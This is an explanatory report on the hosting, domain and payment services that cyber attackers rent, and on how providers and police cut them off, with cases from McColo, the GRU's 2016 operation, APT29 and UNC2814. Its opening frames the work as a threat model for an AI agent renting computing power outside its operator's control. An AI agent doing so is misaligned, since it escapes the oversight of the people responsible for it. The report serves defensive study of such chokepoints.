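# The commercial infrastructure cyber attackers must buy, and where providers cut them off

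## What attackers rent and how providers cut them off

Most cyber attackers rent the internet-connected computers they attack from. A group that steals passwords or extorts companies will typically lease servers from a hosting company, buy web addresses from a domain registrar, pay through a financial service, and give each seller an email address, phone number or document as identification. Any of these sellers can refuse the sale or close the account later. A purchased service is a *chokepoint* when it has so few sellers that refusal by some of them seriously hinders the buyer. Companies, police forces and governments have tried to cut attackers off at chokepoints since at least 2008, with uneven results.

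An AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, could try to rent computing power outside its operator's control. It would have to deal with the same sellers as criminals do. Which of the refusals that hinder criminals would also hinder an agent?

### What one phishing operation buys

In phishing, an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts to get a password or a payment. Microsoft traced how customers of RedVDS, a criminal server-rental service, carried out phishing attacks. Most of what they bought is ordinary merchandise.

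The attackers began by renting a server from RedVDS, which sold what was in effect a virtual private server (VPS), a share of a physical machine that behaves like a separate computer. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) places the VPS in the middle of the hosting market, between dedicated machines, which cost more, and shared hosting, which costs less but gives customers only restricted rights. RedVDS customers paid in cryptocurrency, mostly Bitcoin or Litecoin, and received login details for a remote Windows desktop. They then installed bulk mailers, tools that harvest email addresses, and programs that hide where a connection comes from.

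A server comes with an IP address, the number other machines use to reach it. Addresses come in blocks that belong to an autonomous system (AS), a network or group of networks with its own number in the internet's routing system. Attackers care which address they get because some security filters judge traffic by where it seems to originate. RedVDS owned no data centre and rented from at least five hosting companies in North America and Europe, so a customer could attack an American firm from an American address.

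The RedVDS customers next bought domain names. A registrar sells domain names, while a registry operates an ending, such as .com, and keeps the master database of names with that ending. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, calls the buyer the registrant. The RedVDS customers registered names that differed from those of real suppliers by one similar-looking character. Within 30 days, Microsoft found more than 3,700 such lookalikes on addresses linked to the service.

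After a victim typed a password into a fake sign-in page, the attacker read the victim's mailbox and waited for an invoice to fall due. The attacker then wrote from the lookalike domain to ask for payment into a different bank account. That account belonged to a money mule, a person or front that receives stolen money and passes it on.

Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand money for the key, need much the same infrastructure. They also use their servers for command and control, which means sending instructions to machines they have already broken into and receiving the files stolen from them. The ransomware group BlackByte kept its encryption keys on virtual private servers, according to MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020, last revised September 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques.

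At each purchase, the seller may run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which verifies the buyer's identity before or during the sale. A thorough check might combine proof of identity, company records, a one-cent payment from a bank account and a code that the customer must send back. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, recommends all four to internet providers. Many sellers ask for far less, and MITRE notes that some VPS companies are known for requiring minimal registration details. Buyers can also invent an identity. Before sending their emails, RedVDS customers opened Microsoft 365 business accounts by posing as plausible local firms.

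### Why attackers rent

The most obvious reason attackers buy so many domain names is their low price. Domains cost a few dollars each, and sellers often ask no questions about identity, as Carel Bitter of the blocklist operator Spamhaus remarked when the consulting firm Interisle published *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026). Interisle counted nearly 24 million domain names in more than 30 million phishing, malware and spam attacks over a year. Buyers had registered 11 million of those names in bulk. Attackers expect to lose each name within days or weeks, so they keep the next batch ready.

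Rented machines are just as disposable. MITRE points out that attackers can set them up, change them and shut them down quickly, that a server at a reputable cloud company benefits from that company's reputation, and that investigators struggle to tie a rented machine to the person using it. A group with its own data centre would lack this separation from its machines, and the police could enter the building. State-backed groups seem to reason the same way. MITRE's list of attackers who rent virtual private servers includes Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group that worked from leased servers in the United States. The list now also includes the unidentified intruder who used AI to break into Mexican government systems.

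### From complaint to disconnection

A cut-off usually starts with a report from outside the company that sold the service. Banks look for sites that imitate them, security firms run decoy machines that record attacks, and members of the public forward suspicious emails. Whoever reports the abuse must then work out whom to tell. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual practice. If criminals have hacked an honest website, the complaint goes to the company that hosts it. If the criminals registered the domain themselves, it goes to the registrar. If the host itself is the problem, it goes to the upstream provider, the larger company from which the host rents its machines or internet connection.

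A hosting provider's abuse team handles complaints and suspends customers. An average-sized provider can easily get thousands of complaints a day, many of them machine-written and some of them wrong. For each one, the team can do nothing, forward the complaint to the customer, help the customer repair a hacked machine, suspend the server, or end the contract. The team also has to decide whether the customer is the culprit or another victim. Registrars make a similar judgement. Since 2024, their contracts with ICANN have required them to act promptly once they have "actionable evidence" of abuse, as the DNS Research Federation explains.

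Outsiders rarely see how an abuse team makes decisions. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) draws on records that Dutch fiscal investigators copied when they raided a host with a bad reputation in 2020. Over nine years the company received 1.3 million abuse reports, and the researchers could link only 2.6% of them to any notice to the customer concerned. Without copyright complaints, which made up most of the reports, the figure rises to 9.73%. The researchers found only four customers whom the company had dropped for abuse in that period, all of them for flooding attacks that clogged the company's own network.

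The company did act when its business was threatened. Spamhaus publishes lists of internet addresses that send spam or control hacked machines, and mail systems around the world refuse traffic from those addresses. If a host ignores a listing, Spamhaus can widen it from one address to a block and finally to the whole network, which stops honest customers' email from arriving. In a 2011 message, the company told a customer that it had not cared about the first listings and cared now only because Spamhaus had listed everything. The company sent customers a notice for 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and for 84% of its reports of botnet control servers (machines that direct networks of hacked computers), with six hours to fix the problem. It did almost nothing about tens of thousands of automatic reports of password-guessing attacks sent by the machines under attack.

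These figures come from one company that had come under criminal investigation, so they cannot represent the industry's response rate. The ranking of what worked is more likely to hold elsewhere, since any host has reason to fear losing its connection or its paying customers more than a stranger's email.

Complaints forwarded by Level 3, a network with which the Dutch host exchanged traffic, also led to 93 customer notices. Bijmans and colleagues suggest the host may have feared disconnection. Jhaveri and colleagues report that in 2010 upstream providers did cut off Troyak-AS, a network that housed many control servers for the Zeus banking malware, and the number of Zeus servers visible to trackers dropped sharply. For domain names, the next step up is the registry, which can disable a name when the registrar will not. Courts and police get involved when nobody in the chain acts voluntarily,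 or when investigators want to gather evidence as well as shut down the servers. Dutch police, for example, worked with the host LeaseWeb to study the Bredolab botnet from the inside before they seized its 143 control servers.

Cutting off an attacker further upstream affects more bystanders. An abuse team can suspend one server, whereas an upstream provider that disconnects a host takes all of that host's customers offline. After an intervention in 2014, one provider reported that 1.8 million of its customers were offline, with more than 4 million domains between them. This risk is a good reason to start with the seller closest to the attacker, but it also gives a bad host some protection, because disconnecting it would cut off its honest customers too.

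### Vigilant, careless, deceived and complicit sellers

How far up a complaint must go depends on the seller. A vigilant seller screens its customers and removes abuse within hours of learning about it. It will still have some abuse on its machines, if only because large hosts have many customers and some get hacked. Noroozian and colleagues therefore measure how often abuse occurs at a host separately from how long it lasts. Frequency depends heavily on the host's size and luck, while duration better reflects its attitude.

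A careless seller gets the complaints and lets them lie. Abuse staff cost money, and margins on cheap hosting are thin.

A deceived seller would refuse the customer if it knew the truth. It may be selling to a front company, or to a reseller that leases servers and rents them out again, with the criminals one or two sales further down. CISA and its partners warn that legitimate hosts and cloud companies may unknowingly supply criminals this way. A reseller also slows every complaint, because the host contacts the reseller, which may not pass the complaint on.

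A complicit seller, or *bulletproof host*, knowingly sells to criminals and does not act in good faith on complaints or legal orders. It advertises protection from complaints. Writing to its abuse team is pointless, so pressure has to come from its upstream providers, blocklists or the law.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a host is careless or complicit. Researchers have tried to recognise bulletproof hosts by their network behaviour, for example by how briefly they use a block of addresses before dropping it. Bijmans and colleagues tested this on the Dutch host, which police and industry had both called bulletproof. Of its address announcements, 43% lasted less than half a year, compared with 47% to 81% at three reputable hosts, so the reputable hosts looked worse on this measure. The company's internal messages are more revealing but also more confusing. In 2014 it told a reseller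 to leave for running a bulletproof service, then let the reseller stay after some argument. Bijmans and colleagues see minimum effort and no upfront intent to enable abuse. That may be too generous, because when football's Premier League complained about a streaming customer, staff offered to help the customer by moving its server to a more "offshore" address.

Each kind of seller needs a different remedy. Better information is enough for a deceived seller, and a prompt report is enough for a vigilant one. For a careless seller, ignoring complaints has to cost more than answering them. If the seller is complicit, someone else has to refuse service.

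### Judging a cut-off

A widely reported cut-off may do little harm to attackers. Four measures help show its effect: how far malicious activity fell, how long it stayed down, how much money and time the attackers spent replacing what they lost, and how much of the fall was *displacement*, meaning that cut-off customers moved to another seller instead of giving up. Suppose a host with 100 phishing sites goes offline and 80 of them reappear elsewhere within the week. Counting only the sites on that host would show a 100% fall, even though the total fell by only 20 sites.

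Even the first measure is difficult, because nobody sees all the abuse. Noroozian and colleagues combined eight feeds of abuse data on Dutch networks and found that 93% of the pairs of domain and address appeared in only one feed. A drop in a single feed may mean that the attackers stopped, or that they moved somewhere that feed does not cover. What is counted also matters. In 2013 Microsoft announced that it had disrupted nearly 32% of the infected machines in ZeroAccess, a botnet that earned money from fake clicks on advertisements. Researchers later concluded that the operation had little effect on the botnet's profits.

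Attackers can easily replace a single server or domain name. RedVDS could supply a new server within minutes, and even a new AS number takes a hosting provider only two to five business days to get, according to CISA. Losing infrastructure sets attackers back more when something valuable depends on it. A gang that loses all its control servers and domains at once can no longer reach the computers it has already hacked, and may have to infect new ones.

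Attackers can move between countries as well as between companies. Jhaveri and colleagues describe phishing gangs that registered domains in one country after another, choosing places that gangs had not yet used, where removals were very slow until the local authorities learned what to do.

Attackers can also steal infrastructure instead of buying it. Noroozian and colleagues observe that much criminal activity already runs on the hacked servers of legitimate customers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1584.003 Virtual Private Server* describes attackers who break into a VPS that someone else has paid for and so inherit the owner's good reputation. Others rent what a third party has stolen, and MITRE lists subscriptions to botnets and to relay networks through which an attacker can pass traffic. Theft takes skill, and the owner may notice and clean the machine, so a stolen server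 is an imperfect substitute for a rented one. But theft limits what any chokepoint can achieve, because the name and bank details on a hacked server's account are genuine and would have passed a KYC check at the time of sale.

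## McColo, 2008: a hosting company loses its internet connection

McColo was a small hosting company with servers in an office tower in San Jose, California. On 11 November 2008 its two main upstream providers disconnected it, and within hours worldwide spam volume fell by more than half. The providers acted on evidence from a newspaper reporter, without a court order. Spam took about four months to return to its previous level.

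### What McColo hosted

Most spam in 2008 came from botnets of infected home and office computers, which fetched their instructions from control servers. John, Moshchuk and colleagues (2009), in *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, ran captured botnet programs in a closed test network and compared what the programs tried to send with the spam arriving at the University of Washington. Six botnets sent 79% of that spam, and one of them, Srizbi, sent 35%. Four of the botnets had control servers in the same range of internet addresses, and McColo hosted many of those servers.

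The control servers rarely moved. The Rustock botnet used a single address for the 164 days researchers watched it. In Rustock, Srizbi and a third botnet, Pushdo, the program on each infected machine contained the servers' addresses. This was simple and worked well as long as the host stayed online.

Joe Stewart of the security firm SecureWorks complained to McColo several times about sites it hosted. Each time, the company claimed to be dealing with the problem, then moved the sites to another part of its network (Krebs, 2008, *Junk e-mail drops after providers disconnect a California firm*). Its customers also included fake pharmacies and a gang that stole bank passwords. One researcher counted at least 40 sites that showed child sexual abuse images or collected payment for them. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* says whoever controlled the company was in Moscow, although its postal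 addresses and network were American.

### The precedent of Atrivo

Two months earlier, another Californian host had lost its connection in much the same way. On 28 August 2008, HostExploit's *Report Slams U.S. Host as Major Source of Badware* (2008) announced a study of crime on the network of Atrivo, which also traded as Intercage. By late September, only one upstream provider, Pacific Internet Exchange, still carried Atrivo's traffic. *Accused of Tolerating Scammers, an ISP Goes Dark* (2008) reported that Pacific Internet Exchange stopped doing so on the night of 20 September. Atrivo's president, Emil Kacperski, suspected that Spamhaus had put pressure on the provider, but in an email reproduced in Thomas's *Atrivo/Intercage* (2008), he blamed the larger carrier NTT instead.

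Spam fell for only a few days after Atrivo was cut off, eWeek reported from figures by the email security company MessageLabs. Atrivo's customers had had weeks of warning. The day after the cut-off, Ferguson (2008), in *Atrivo/Intercage*, told other network engineers that many of Atrivo's address blocks had already moved to other networks. Infected machines can still reach a control server that keeps its address, so these moves probably explain much of the quick recovery. Other customers went to McColo. According to Spamhaus, many of the control servers there had started out at Atrivo. Atrivo's disconnection had therefore pushed more of the spam business into a single building, which made disconnecting McColo more valuable.

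### Two upstream providers disconnect McColo

Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro was one of ten researchers who had spent up to two years documenting McColo. They had first tried to get McColo to change, but it "played a shell game", Ferguson said in Computerworld's *Hosting firm shutdown forces botnets to relocate* (2008), and might at most change the address of one domain.

Brian Krebs, a reporter at The Washington Post, spent four months collecting such findings. On Monday 10 November, he sent them to the two providers that managed more than 90% of McColo's connection to the internet, according to a Krebs post quoted in the mailing-list thread *McColo* (2008). Hurricane Electric looked into the matter briefly. "Within the hour we had terminated all of our connections to them," its spokesman Benny Ng said. The other provider, Global Crossing, declined to discuss its decision.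 Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that the email security company IronPort saw McColo's connection disappear at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday.

John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, doubted that either provider had been unaware of McColo's business. In *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008), Ng said that Hurricane Electric checked blocklists for customers who sent spam, but McColo's control servers sent none themselves and instead directed other people's computers to send it. Reading customers' traffic, he said, would have broken privacy law. The technical point is sound, but Spamhaus had been warning about McColo for several years, so the providers could have asked about the company earlier.

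### How far spam fell

Several organisations counted spam before and after the disconnection. Academic measurements came later, from John and colleagues and from *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009).

| Who measured | What they counted | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| IronPort, in Krebs and Computerworld | Spam volume, as an email security company | About 66% by Tuesday evening; 58% on Thursday compared with Monday |
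| SpamCop, in Krebs | Spam messages per second | From about 40 to about 10 |
| Spamhaus | All delivery attempts, before filtering | About 60% |
| John and colleagues | Spam reaching the University of Washington | Almost 60% |
| Mori and colleagues | Spam at a Tokyo company and at a research-network site, over months | Roughly 40–50% |

Other published estimates of the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus attributed the low estimates to administrators who counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Those blocklists had already been stopping most of the botnets' spam, so these administrators saw little change.

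Some filters showed a larger fall in spam than there was overall. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined the mail of a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of the provider's filters rejected messages to addresses that did not exist. It rejected 900,000 messages on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterwards.

The best estimate for the first days is a fall of about 60%, since Spamhaus counted spam before filtering and the university's figure agrees. There is also good evidence that McColo's disconnection caused the fall. Mori and colleagues could recognise Srizbi's messages by the unusual way infected machines opened connections. Srizbi sent 30–45% of the spam the Tokyo company received in the spring and summer of 2008, and 6% in January 2009.

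### How the botnets came back

McColo's owners still had their servers. On Saturday 15 November they found a reseller that connected them to the San Jose branch of Telia, a European network. The servers came back at their old addresses, so the infected machines could find them again. Telia withdrew the connection by Sunday, after complaints. By then Rustock's owners had regained control of 10,000 to 15,000 of an estimated 100,000 infected machines, according to the security company FireEye. They switched some of these to a control server in Russia (Keizer, 2008, *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*).

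Srizbi had a fallback that did not need McColo. When an infected machine could not reach its control server, the program calculated a new set of domain names every three days and tried to connect to those. Srizbi's owners knew the names in advance, so they could register them and point them to a new server.

FireEye reverse-engineered the program, worked out the same names and registered a couple of hundred of them first. This kept the owners out for about two weeks. It also gave the researchers the address of every infected machine that connected (Wolf, 2009, *The Day Spam Stopped (The Srizbi Botnet Takedown)*). FireEye counted 450,000 addresses of machines searching for the lost servers (Dunn, 2008, *Srizbi botnet flounders after McColo shutdown*).

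Then FireEye stopped, because it could not afford to keep buying names. It had needed to register every name in every cycle, since the criminals could regain control with just one. They registered all five names in the next cycle, and on 25 November the infected machines reached new control servers in Estonia, which updated the program on each machine and ordered it to send spam. By then FireEye was discussing with Microsoft, the registry operator VeriSign and the registrar Network Solutions how they might help pay for such registrations in future.

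Srizbi's return was weaker than it first looked. Mori and colleagues found that the old version of the program never reappeared after 11 November. A newer version came back about two weeks later but spread less widely. In February 2009 Microsoft added Srizbi to the malware removal tool it distributes with Windows, which may have reduced it further. A year after the disconnection, Silicon UK quoted a researcher who said Srizbi had never recovered but Rustock had.

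Spammers who had rented Srizbi could rent another botnet. Cutwail, which lost little in the disconnection, sent more spam soon afterwards, and a Sophos overview suggests that it gained customers from its rivals. By January it controlled 175,000 computers and was the largest spam botnet on SecureWorks' list, eWeek reported.

Total spam recovered at different speeds in different places. Spam at the University of Washington was back to about 80% of its earlier level by February 2009. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), based on email to more than 50,000 businesses, dates the full recovery to the second half of March. Spam at the research-network site that Mori and colleagues studied had almost recovered in April, but the Tokyo company was still receiving less than before in early May. The effect was long for a takedown. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware delivery networks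 targeted for takedown, cites earlier statistical work on spam from individual internet providers, which found that most takedowns had little remaining effect after six weeks.

### Why later disconnections achieved less

Several of the largest botnets depended on McColo, which depended on two upstream providers. Both providers cut it off at about the same time and with little warning, so the botnet owners could not first send new addresses to their infected machines, as they might have done if the providers had left one by one. The owners could easily rent new servers, but several hundred thousand machines were still trying to connect to McColo's addresses.

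Spamhaus expected that the gangs would have to infect many new computers with programs that did not connect to McColo. But criminals have to do this only once, because they can design the next botnet differently. By January 2009, Stewart observed, Rustock seemed to be relying more on domain names and less on fixed addresses. An owner can point a domain name at a new server within hours. Google suggested, as one possible reading of its figures, that some spammers were also running their botnets below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to another host. Virus Bulletin's *Botnets becoming more robust* (December 2009) reported that criminals had controlled the Zeus botnet through Amazon's cloud service, which no upstream provider would disconnect as a whole.

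The next disconnections had far less effect on spam. Spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after another host, Real Host, did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). Google added that the anti-spam community then shifted its focus from hosts to botnets. Criminal sellers also learned to spread their servers across many suppliers, as RedVDS later did.

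Stewart had predicted this in the week of the disconnection. When the Russian Business Network, a host in St Petersburg, lost its upstream providers in late 2007, its customers had scattered, and Stewart preferred to know where the bad traffic came from. Jon Praed, a lawyer who had sued spammers, disagreed. He argued that if enough providers refused such customers, the criminals would end up in fewer places and pay more to be there.

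The recoveries of 2009 support Stewart's view, at least on the volume of spam. Praed's prediction about cost is harder to check because spammers do not disclose what they spend. The prediction also depended on many providers refusing service, and Ben Feinstein of SecureWorks doubted that providers elsewhere would respond as the two American ones had.

### A decision without a court

Many people who fought spam were delighted with the disconnection and complained mainly that it had come so late. The police had not managed to take McColo offline. A federal official told Krebs privately that the authorities had been investigating the company but were struggling to build a case that would convince a jury. American hosting companies were generally not liable for what customers did on their servers, according to the former prosecutor Mark Rasch, except in cases of copyright violations and child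 sexual abuse images. A provider in Buffalo had pleaded guilty in 2001 after it knowingly left such images online, so prosecutors had one possible charge against McColo. The charge for spam was less obvious, as Bambenek pointed out in *McColo* (2008), and another engineer replied that a badly written new law could be dangerous.

Other network engineers were uneasy. Kee Hinckley, whose message Evron (2008) quoted in the same thread, asked whether anyone had involved the police before the disconnection and worried that cutting McColo off would make prosecution harder. Hinckley wrote that investigators had to follow the money to catch the people responsible. Spamhaus welcomed the disconnection but also assumed that it had sidelined any investigation of McColo's customers.

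*McColo* (Newman, 2008) compared the disconnection to a "community lynching". Newman worked at the National White Collar Crime Center, which supports American police forces, and argued that the police would act on well-prepared evidence, though more slowly than an upstream provider could.

McColo lost its connection without a hearing or a criminal charge, and honest customers had no say. After Atrivo was disconnected, one engineer asked Kacperski what would happen to Atrivo's "loyal legit customers" and whether they would get refunds.

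The most practical objection is that disconnecting a host doesn't secure the evidence. An upstream provider can stop carrying traffic, but it has no right to touch the servers. McColo's servers stayed in the San Jose tower under their owners' control, and the owners had them back online four days later. Police with a warrant could have seized the machines, along with any records of who had rented them.

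## Russian state hackers as paying customers, 2016 and 2025

In July 2018 an American grand jury charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the hacking of the Democratic Party and American election authorities in 2016. The GRU had its own server in Moscow, but its officers ran the break-ins through machines, domain names and accounts that they obtained from ordinary companies under false names. Purchase records helped prosecutors describe the operation in detail. In 2025 Amazon found hackers from another Russian intelligence service in its cloud.

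The GRU could have afforded its own data centres, but a Moscow address would have revealed its link to Russia. A connection from an office in Washington to a server in Arizona looks ordinary.

### What the GRU bought

According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), the officers broke into the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which supports candidates for the House of Representatives, in April 2016. From there they broke into the Democratic National Committee (DNC). They installed a program called X-Agent, which recorded what employees typed, took pictures of their screens, and sent both to a server that the GRU had leased in Arizona. Stolen documents went to another leased computer, in Illinois.

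The Russian officers leased a server in Malaysia to host DCLeaks, a website where they posed as American activists and published stolen emails. They also opened accounts with the cloud company that the DNC used. In September 2016, they copied some of the DNC's systems hosted by that company and moved the copies into their own accounts.

Some of the domain names the officers bought imitated those of Google's sign-in pages and a fundraising platform. After hacking the DCCC's website, they redirected its visitors to the fake fundraising address. They also bought an account with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides where its user is connecting from.

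The hackers paid mainly in bitcoin, which let them avoid banks that might have asked who they were. Prosecutors allege that they laundered the equivalent of more than $95,000 to buy infrastructure. Some of the bitcoin came from mining, in which people earn new coins by using their computers to process transactions. American companies that handle payments for hosts and registrars processed many of the purchases.

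The hackers bought the DCLeaks domain under the name "Carrie Feehan" of New York, an invented person. Other orders gave addresses such as "usa Denver AZ", or rows of random letters. The indictment mentions no seller that refused an order because of such details. A seller could have spotted the random letters by glancing at the form, but would have needed a proper know-your-customer (KYC) check to detect an invented name with a plausible address.

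### How the payments connected the operation

The officers tried to keep their purchases from being linked by using hundreds of email accounts, in some cases a new one for each purchase, but they often paid from the same funds.

Bitcoin's public ledger lists every payment but identifies the parties only by addresses, which are strings of characters. To find out who is behind an address, investigators need another record, such as an email or an invoice. One GRU mailbox held hundreds of payment requests from about 100 other accounts. On 1 February 2016, for example, it received an instruction to send exactly 0.026043 bitcoin to a certain address, and a matching payment appeared on the ledger shortly afterwards. The indictment does not explain how investigators got the emails.

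Shared money and shared accounts connected purchases that had different names on them:

| What the purchases shared | What this connected |
|---|---|
| An account at a cryptocurrency service | The DCLeaks domain and a virtual private server |
| The email address given for that server | The server and a link-shortening account used to phish the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign |
| Funds at one bitcoin address | The Malaysian server that hosted DCLeaks and a VPN account used to run the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0" |
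| Bitcoin from the GRU's mining | The DCLeaks domain, the fake Google domains, and the false identity that renewed a domain written into X-Agent |

The same money paid for Guccifer 2.0 and DCLeaks, which both released stolen documents, and the money behind DCLeaks had also paid for infrastructure used to hack the DNC. These connections undermined the GRU's cover stories, including Guccifer 2.0's claim to be a lone Romanian hacker with no link to the Russian government.

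Purchase records alone would probably not have led to twelve named officers. The indictment gives their ranks and departments, and lists phrases that someone looked up on the GRU's Moscow server on the afternoon of 15 June 2016, about two hours before many of them appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post. A hosting company in Arizona could hardly have known about those searches, so the prosecutors must have had other sources. The US Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses* notes that the charges are only allegations and that the defendants are presumed innocent unless a jury convicts them.

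Journalists had already used a seller's records in the same way. In November 2017 the BBC's *Russian Fancy Bear hackers' UK link revealed* drew on the files of Crookservers, a small reseller whose servers belonged to a company in France and Canada. The GRU hacking group that the security industry calls Fancy Bear had spent at least $6,000 there over three years. One of its servers controlled the malware in an attack on the German parliament. The account that paid for it also paid, under other false names, for a server that received traffic diverted from a Nigerian government website and another with apparent links to spyware for Apple devices. The same payment details led to eight more servers whose purpose is unknown.

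Crookservers deleted the server used against the German parliament in June 2015, after press reports about the attack, and says it closed the hackers' accounts that year. By April 2016 the GRU was running X-Agent from a server in Arizona. Losing one reseller therefore delayed the GRU by ten months at most, and probably far less, since it could have rented elsewhere the same week. Investigators connected the German and American attacks because the old server's address appeared in malware used against the DNC, although the hackers no longer controlled that server.

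The GRU does not seem to have changed its buying habits quickly. A second indictment, issued in October 2018 over attacks on anti-doping and sports officials, also described servers and domains bought mostly with bitcoin, according to CoinDesk's *Another US Indictment Links Bitcoin to Covert Russian Intelligence Activity* (2018). Three of its seven defendants were also among the twelve charged in the first indictment.

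### Amazon cuts off APT29

The American and British governments attribute the hacking group APT29 to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The SVR often rents virtual private servers through resellers, using false identities and cryptocurrency, according to *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations* (2021), by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. In one intrusion in 2018, the hackers read stolen mailboxes only from servers in the victim's country and seldom used the same server for two mailboxes.

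This separation makes it harder to link purchases to one another, as the prosecutors did with the GRU's, but a group's buying habits can still be recognisable. In 2020 the SVR got into many organisations through a tampered SolarWinds software update. The FBI noted that the hackers had bought and managed their infrastructure much as they had in earlier SVR intrusions.

In August 2025 Amazon announced that it had disrupted an APT29 campaign (The Hacker News, 2025). *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia’s APT29*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the company found several domain names using a tool it had built to detect the group's infrastructure. Those domain names led Amazon to legitimate websites that the group had hacked. Code on the hacked sites sent about 10% of visitors to the group's own domains, which showed them an imitation of the page that Cloudflare,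 a web security company, uses to check that a visitor is human.

The group wanted access to Microsoft accounts. Microsoft offers a sign-in method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. The device displays a code, and the owner enters it on a Microsoft page using a computer or phone. An attacker can start this process and persuade someone else to enter the code on the genuine Microsoft page, which signs the attacker's device in to the victim's account.

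Amazon isolated the "affected" virtual machines in its cloud, worked with Cloudflare and other providers to disrupt the domains, and shared what it had learned with Microsoft. Amazon's wording doesn't make clear whether APT29 had rented the machines or taken over another customer's. Renting seems more likely, because Amazon says the group then moved to another cloud provider. The code on the hacked websites was useless once the domains it pointed to stopped working, so nobody had to clean every site first.

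APT29 then registered new domains, again imitating Cloudflare and asking visitors for Microsoft codes. It also moved the redirection from code in the visitor's browser to a server. AWS calls the adaptation rapid but gives no dates. AWS also does not say how many people the group deceived before or after the cut-off, so the effect on the number of victims is unknown. Amazon kept tracking the group after it left Amazon's cloud, and disrupted the new infrastructure as well.

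By February 2026, part of APT29 was again tricking people into entering such codes, according to Microsoft (2026). From May it tampered with Wi-Fi networks in hotels and similar venues, so that some guests who connected received malware disguised as a software update. In July it also used the sign-in trick on some of these guests. It used AI to support a significant portion of the work.

APT29 had prepared for being cut off. Its control panel carried the name of a made-up cloud company, which Microsoft thinks was meant to reassure any hosting provider that came across it. The panel could also send a new list of servers to every infected computer that was online. Unlike the botnet owners at McColo, APT29 could therefore replace a server before or soon after a provider shut it down, as long as some of its other servers still worked.

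### A Chinese group loses its Google accounts

A cut-off in February 2026 may have done more damage. Google shut down the cloud projects and accounts of UNC2814, a suspected Chinese espionage group that had broken into 53 organisations in 42 countries, mostly telecommunications companies and governments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes how the group used a Google Sheets spreadsheet for command and control. Its malware read instructions from one cell and wrote stolen data to others, which looked to the victim's security staff like an employee using the spreadsheet.

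Each infected machine needed the group's Google account to open the spreadsheet, so when Google disabled the account, the malware everywhere stopped receiving instructions. The group had a second way into at least one victim, an encrypted connection to a server outside Google. Google and its partners so disabled all the other infrastructure they knew of, including domains the group had used before. They notified the victims and published a list of addresses and domains for other companies to block.

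Google's investigators found settings on one victim's machine suggesting that UNC2814 had been using the same connection infrastructure since July 2018.

Google Threat Intelligence Group expected UNC2814 to work hard to return but thought it would not easily rebuild access on this scale. This is plausible because a new Google account would not reconnect the old malware. The group would have to break back into the machines of victims who now knew they had been hacked. However, Google made the forecast a week after its own operation, too early to measure how long the effect would last.

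### Can a state replace whatever it loses?

The best-documented test of this objection involves a third Russian agency, the domestic security service FSB. The Citizen Lab's *Disrupting COLDRIVER* (2024) explains that several governments attribute to the FSB a phishing group that Microsoft calls Star Blizzard and others call ColdRiver. From October 2024 Microsoft and the US Department of Justice seized or took down more than 180 of the group's websites. By January 2025 Microsoft described the impact as short-term. The group had quickly moved to new domains and begun targeting WhatsApp accounts as well. It was still active two years after the first seizures. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations*, reported that it had taken over an administrator's account at an American organisation in late 2025 and stayed inside for months.

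The objection therefore holds for servers and domains, which cost a government almost nothing. The GRU's alleged $95,000 would pay only a few intelligence officers for a year.

When Microsoft announced the first seizures in *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* (2024), it accepted that Star Blizzard would keep building new infrastructure, but noted that this takes time and the US presidential election was a month away. A short interruption can matter if the attacker has a deadline. Microsoft also expected the court case to let it seize new domains faster and obtain more information about the group. It did not estimate how many attacks the seizures prevented, so it is only a reasonable guess that they helped before the election.

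States can also steal some infrastructure instead of buying it. In 2026 the GRU's hackers were breaking into internet routers to collect passwords, according to The Insider's *Hackers from the GRU-linked Fancy Bear group are infiltrating routers*. They redirected the traffic to servers they controlled, which they still had to obtain. The SVR reaches victims in North America almost entirely through proxy networks, often made up of home or mobile internet connections, but it still leases servers through resellers, according to the FBI's *Update on SVR Cyber Operations and Vulnerability Exploitation* (2024).

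Exposure is harder for a state to undo. According to the FBI, when the SVR suspects that someone has discovered an intrusion, it quickly tries to destroy its servers and the evidence on them. But it cannot delete a reseller's invoices or a payment on the bitcoin ledger. Such records helped connect GRU operations two years after Crookservers had closed the accounts. Defenders can also use what they learn from one campaign to interrupt the next, as Amazon did with a detection tool built around APT29's infrastructure.

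Public exposure also has limits, because the attackers read the same reports. In December 2023 Microsoft named the registrar from which Star Blizzard bought most of its domains. An update to Microsoft's *Star Blizzard increases sophistication and evasion in ongoing attacks* (2023) reports that the group began to spread its purchases over several registrars during 2024. This made new domains harder to find by watching a single registrar, but the records of the old ones remained.

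## Domain names: identity rules, registrar duties and seizures

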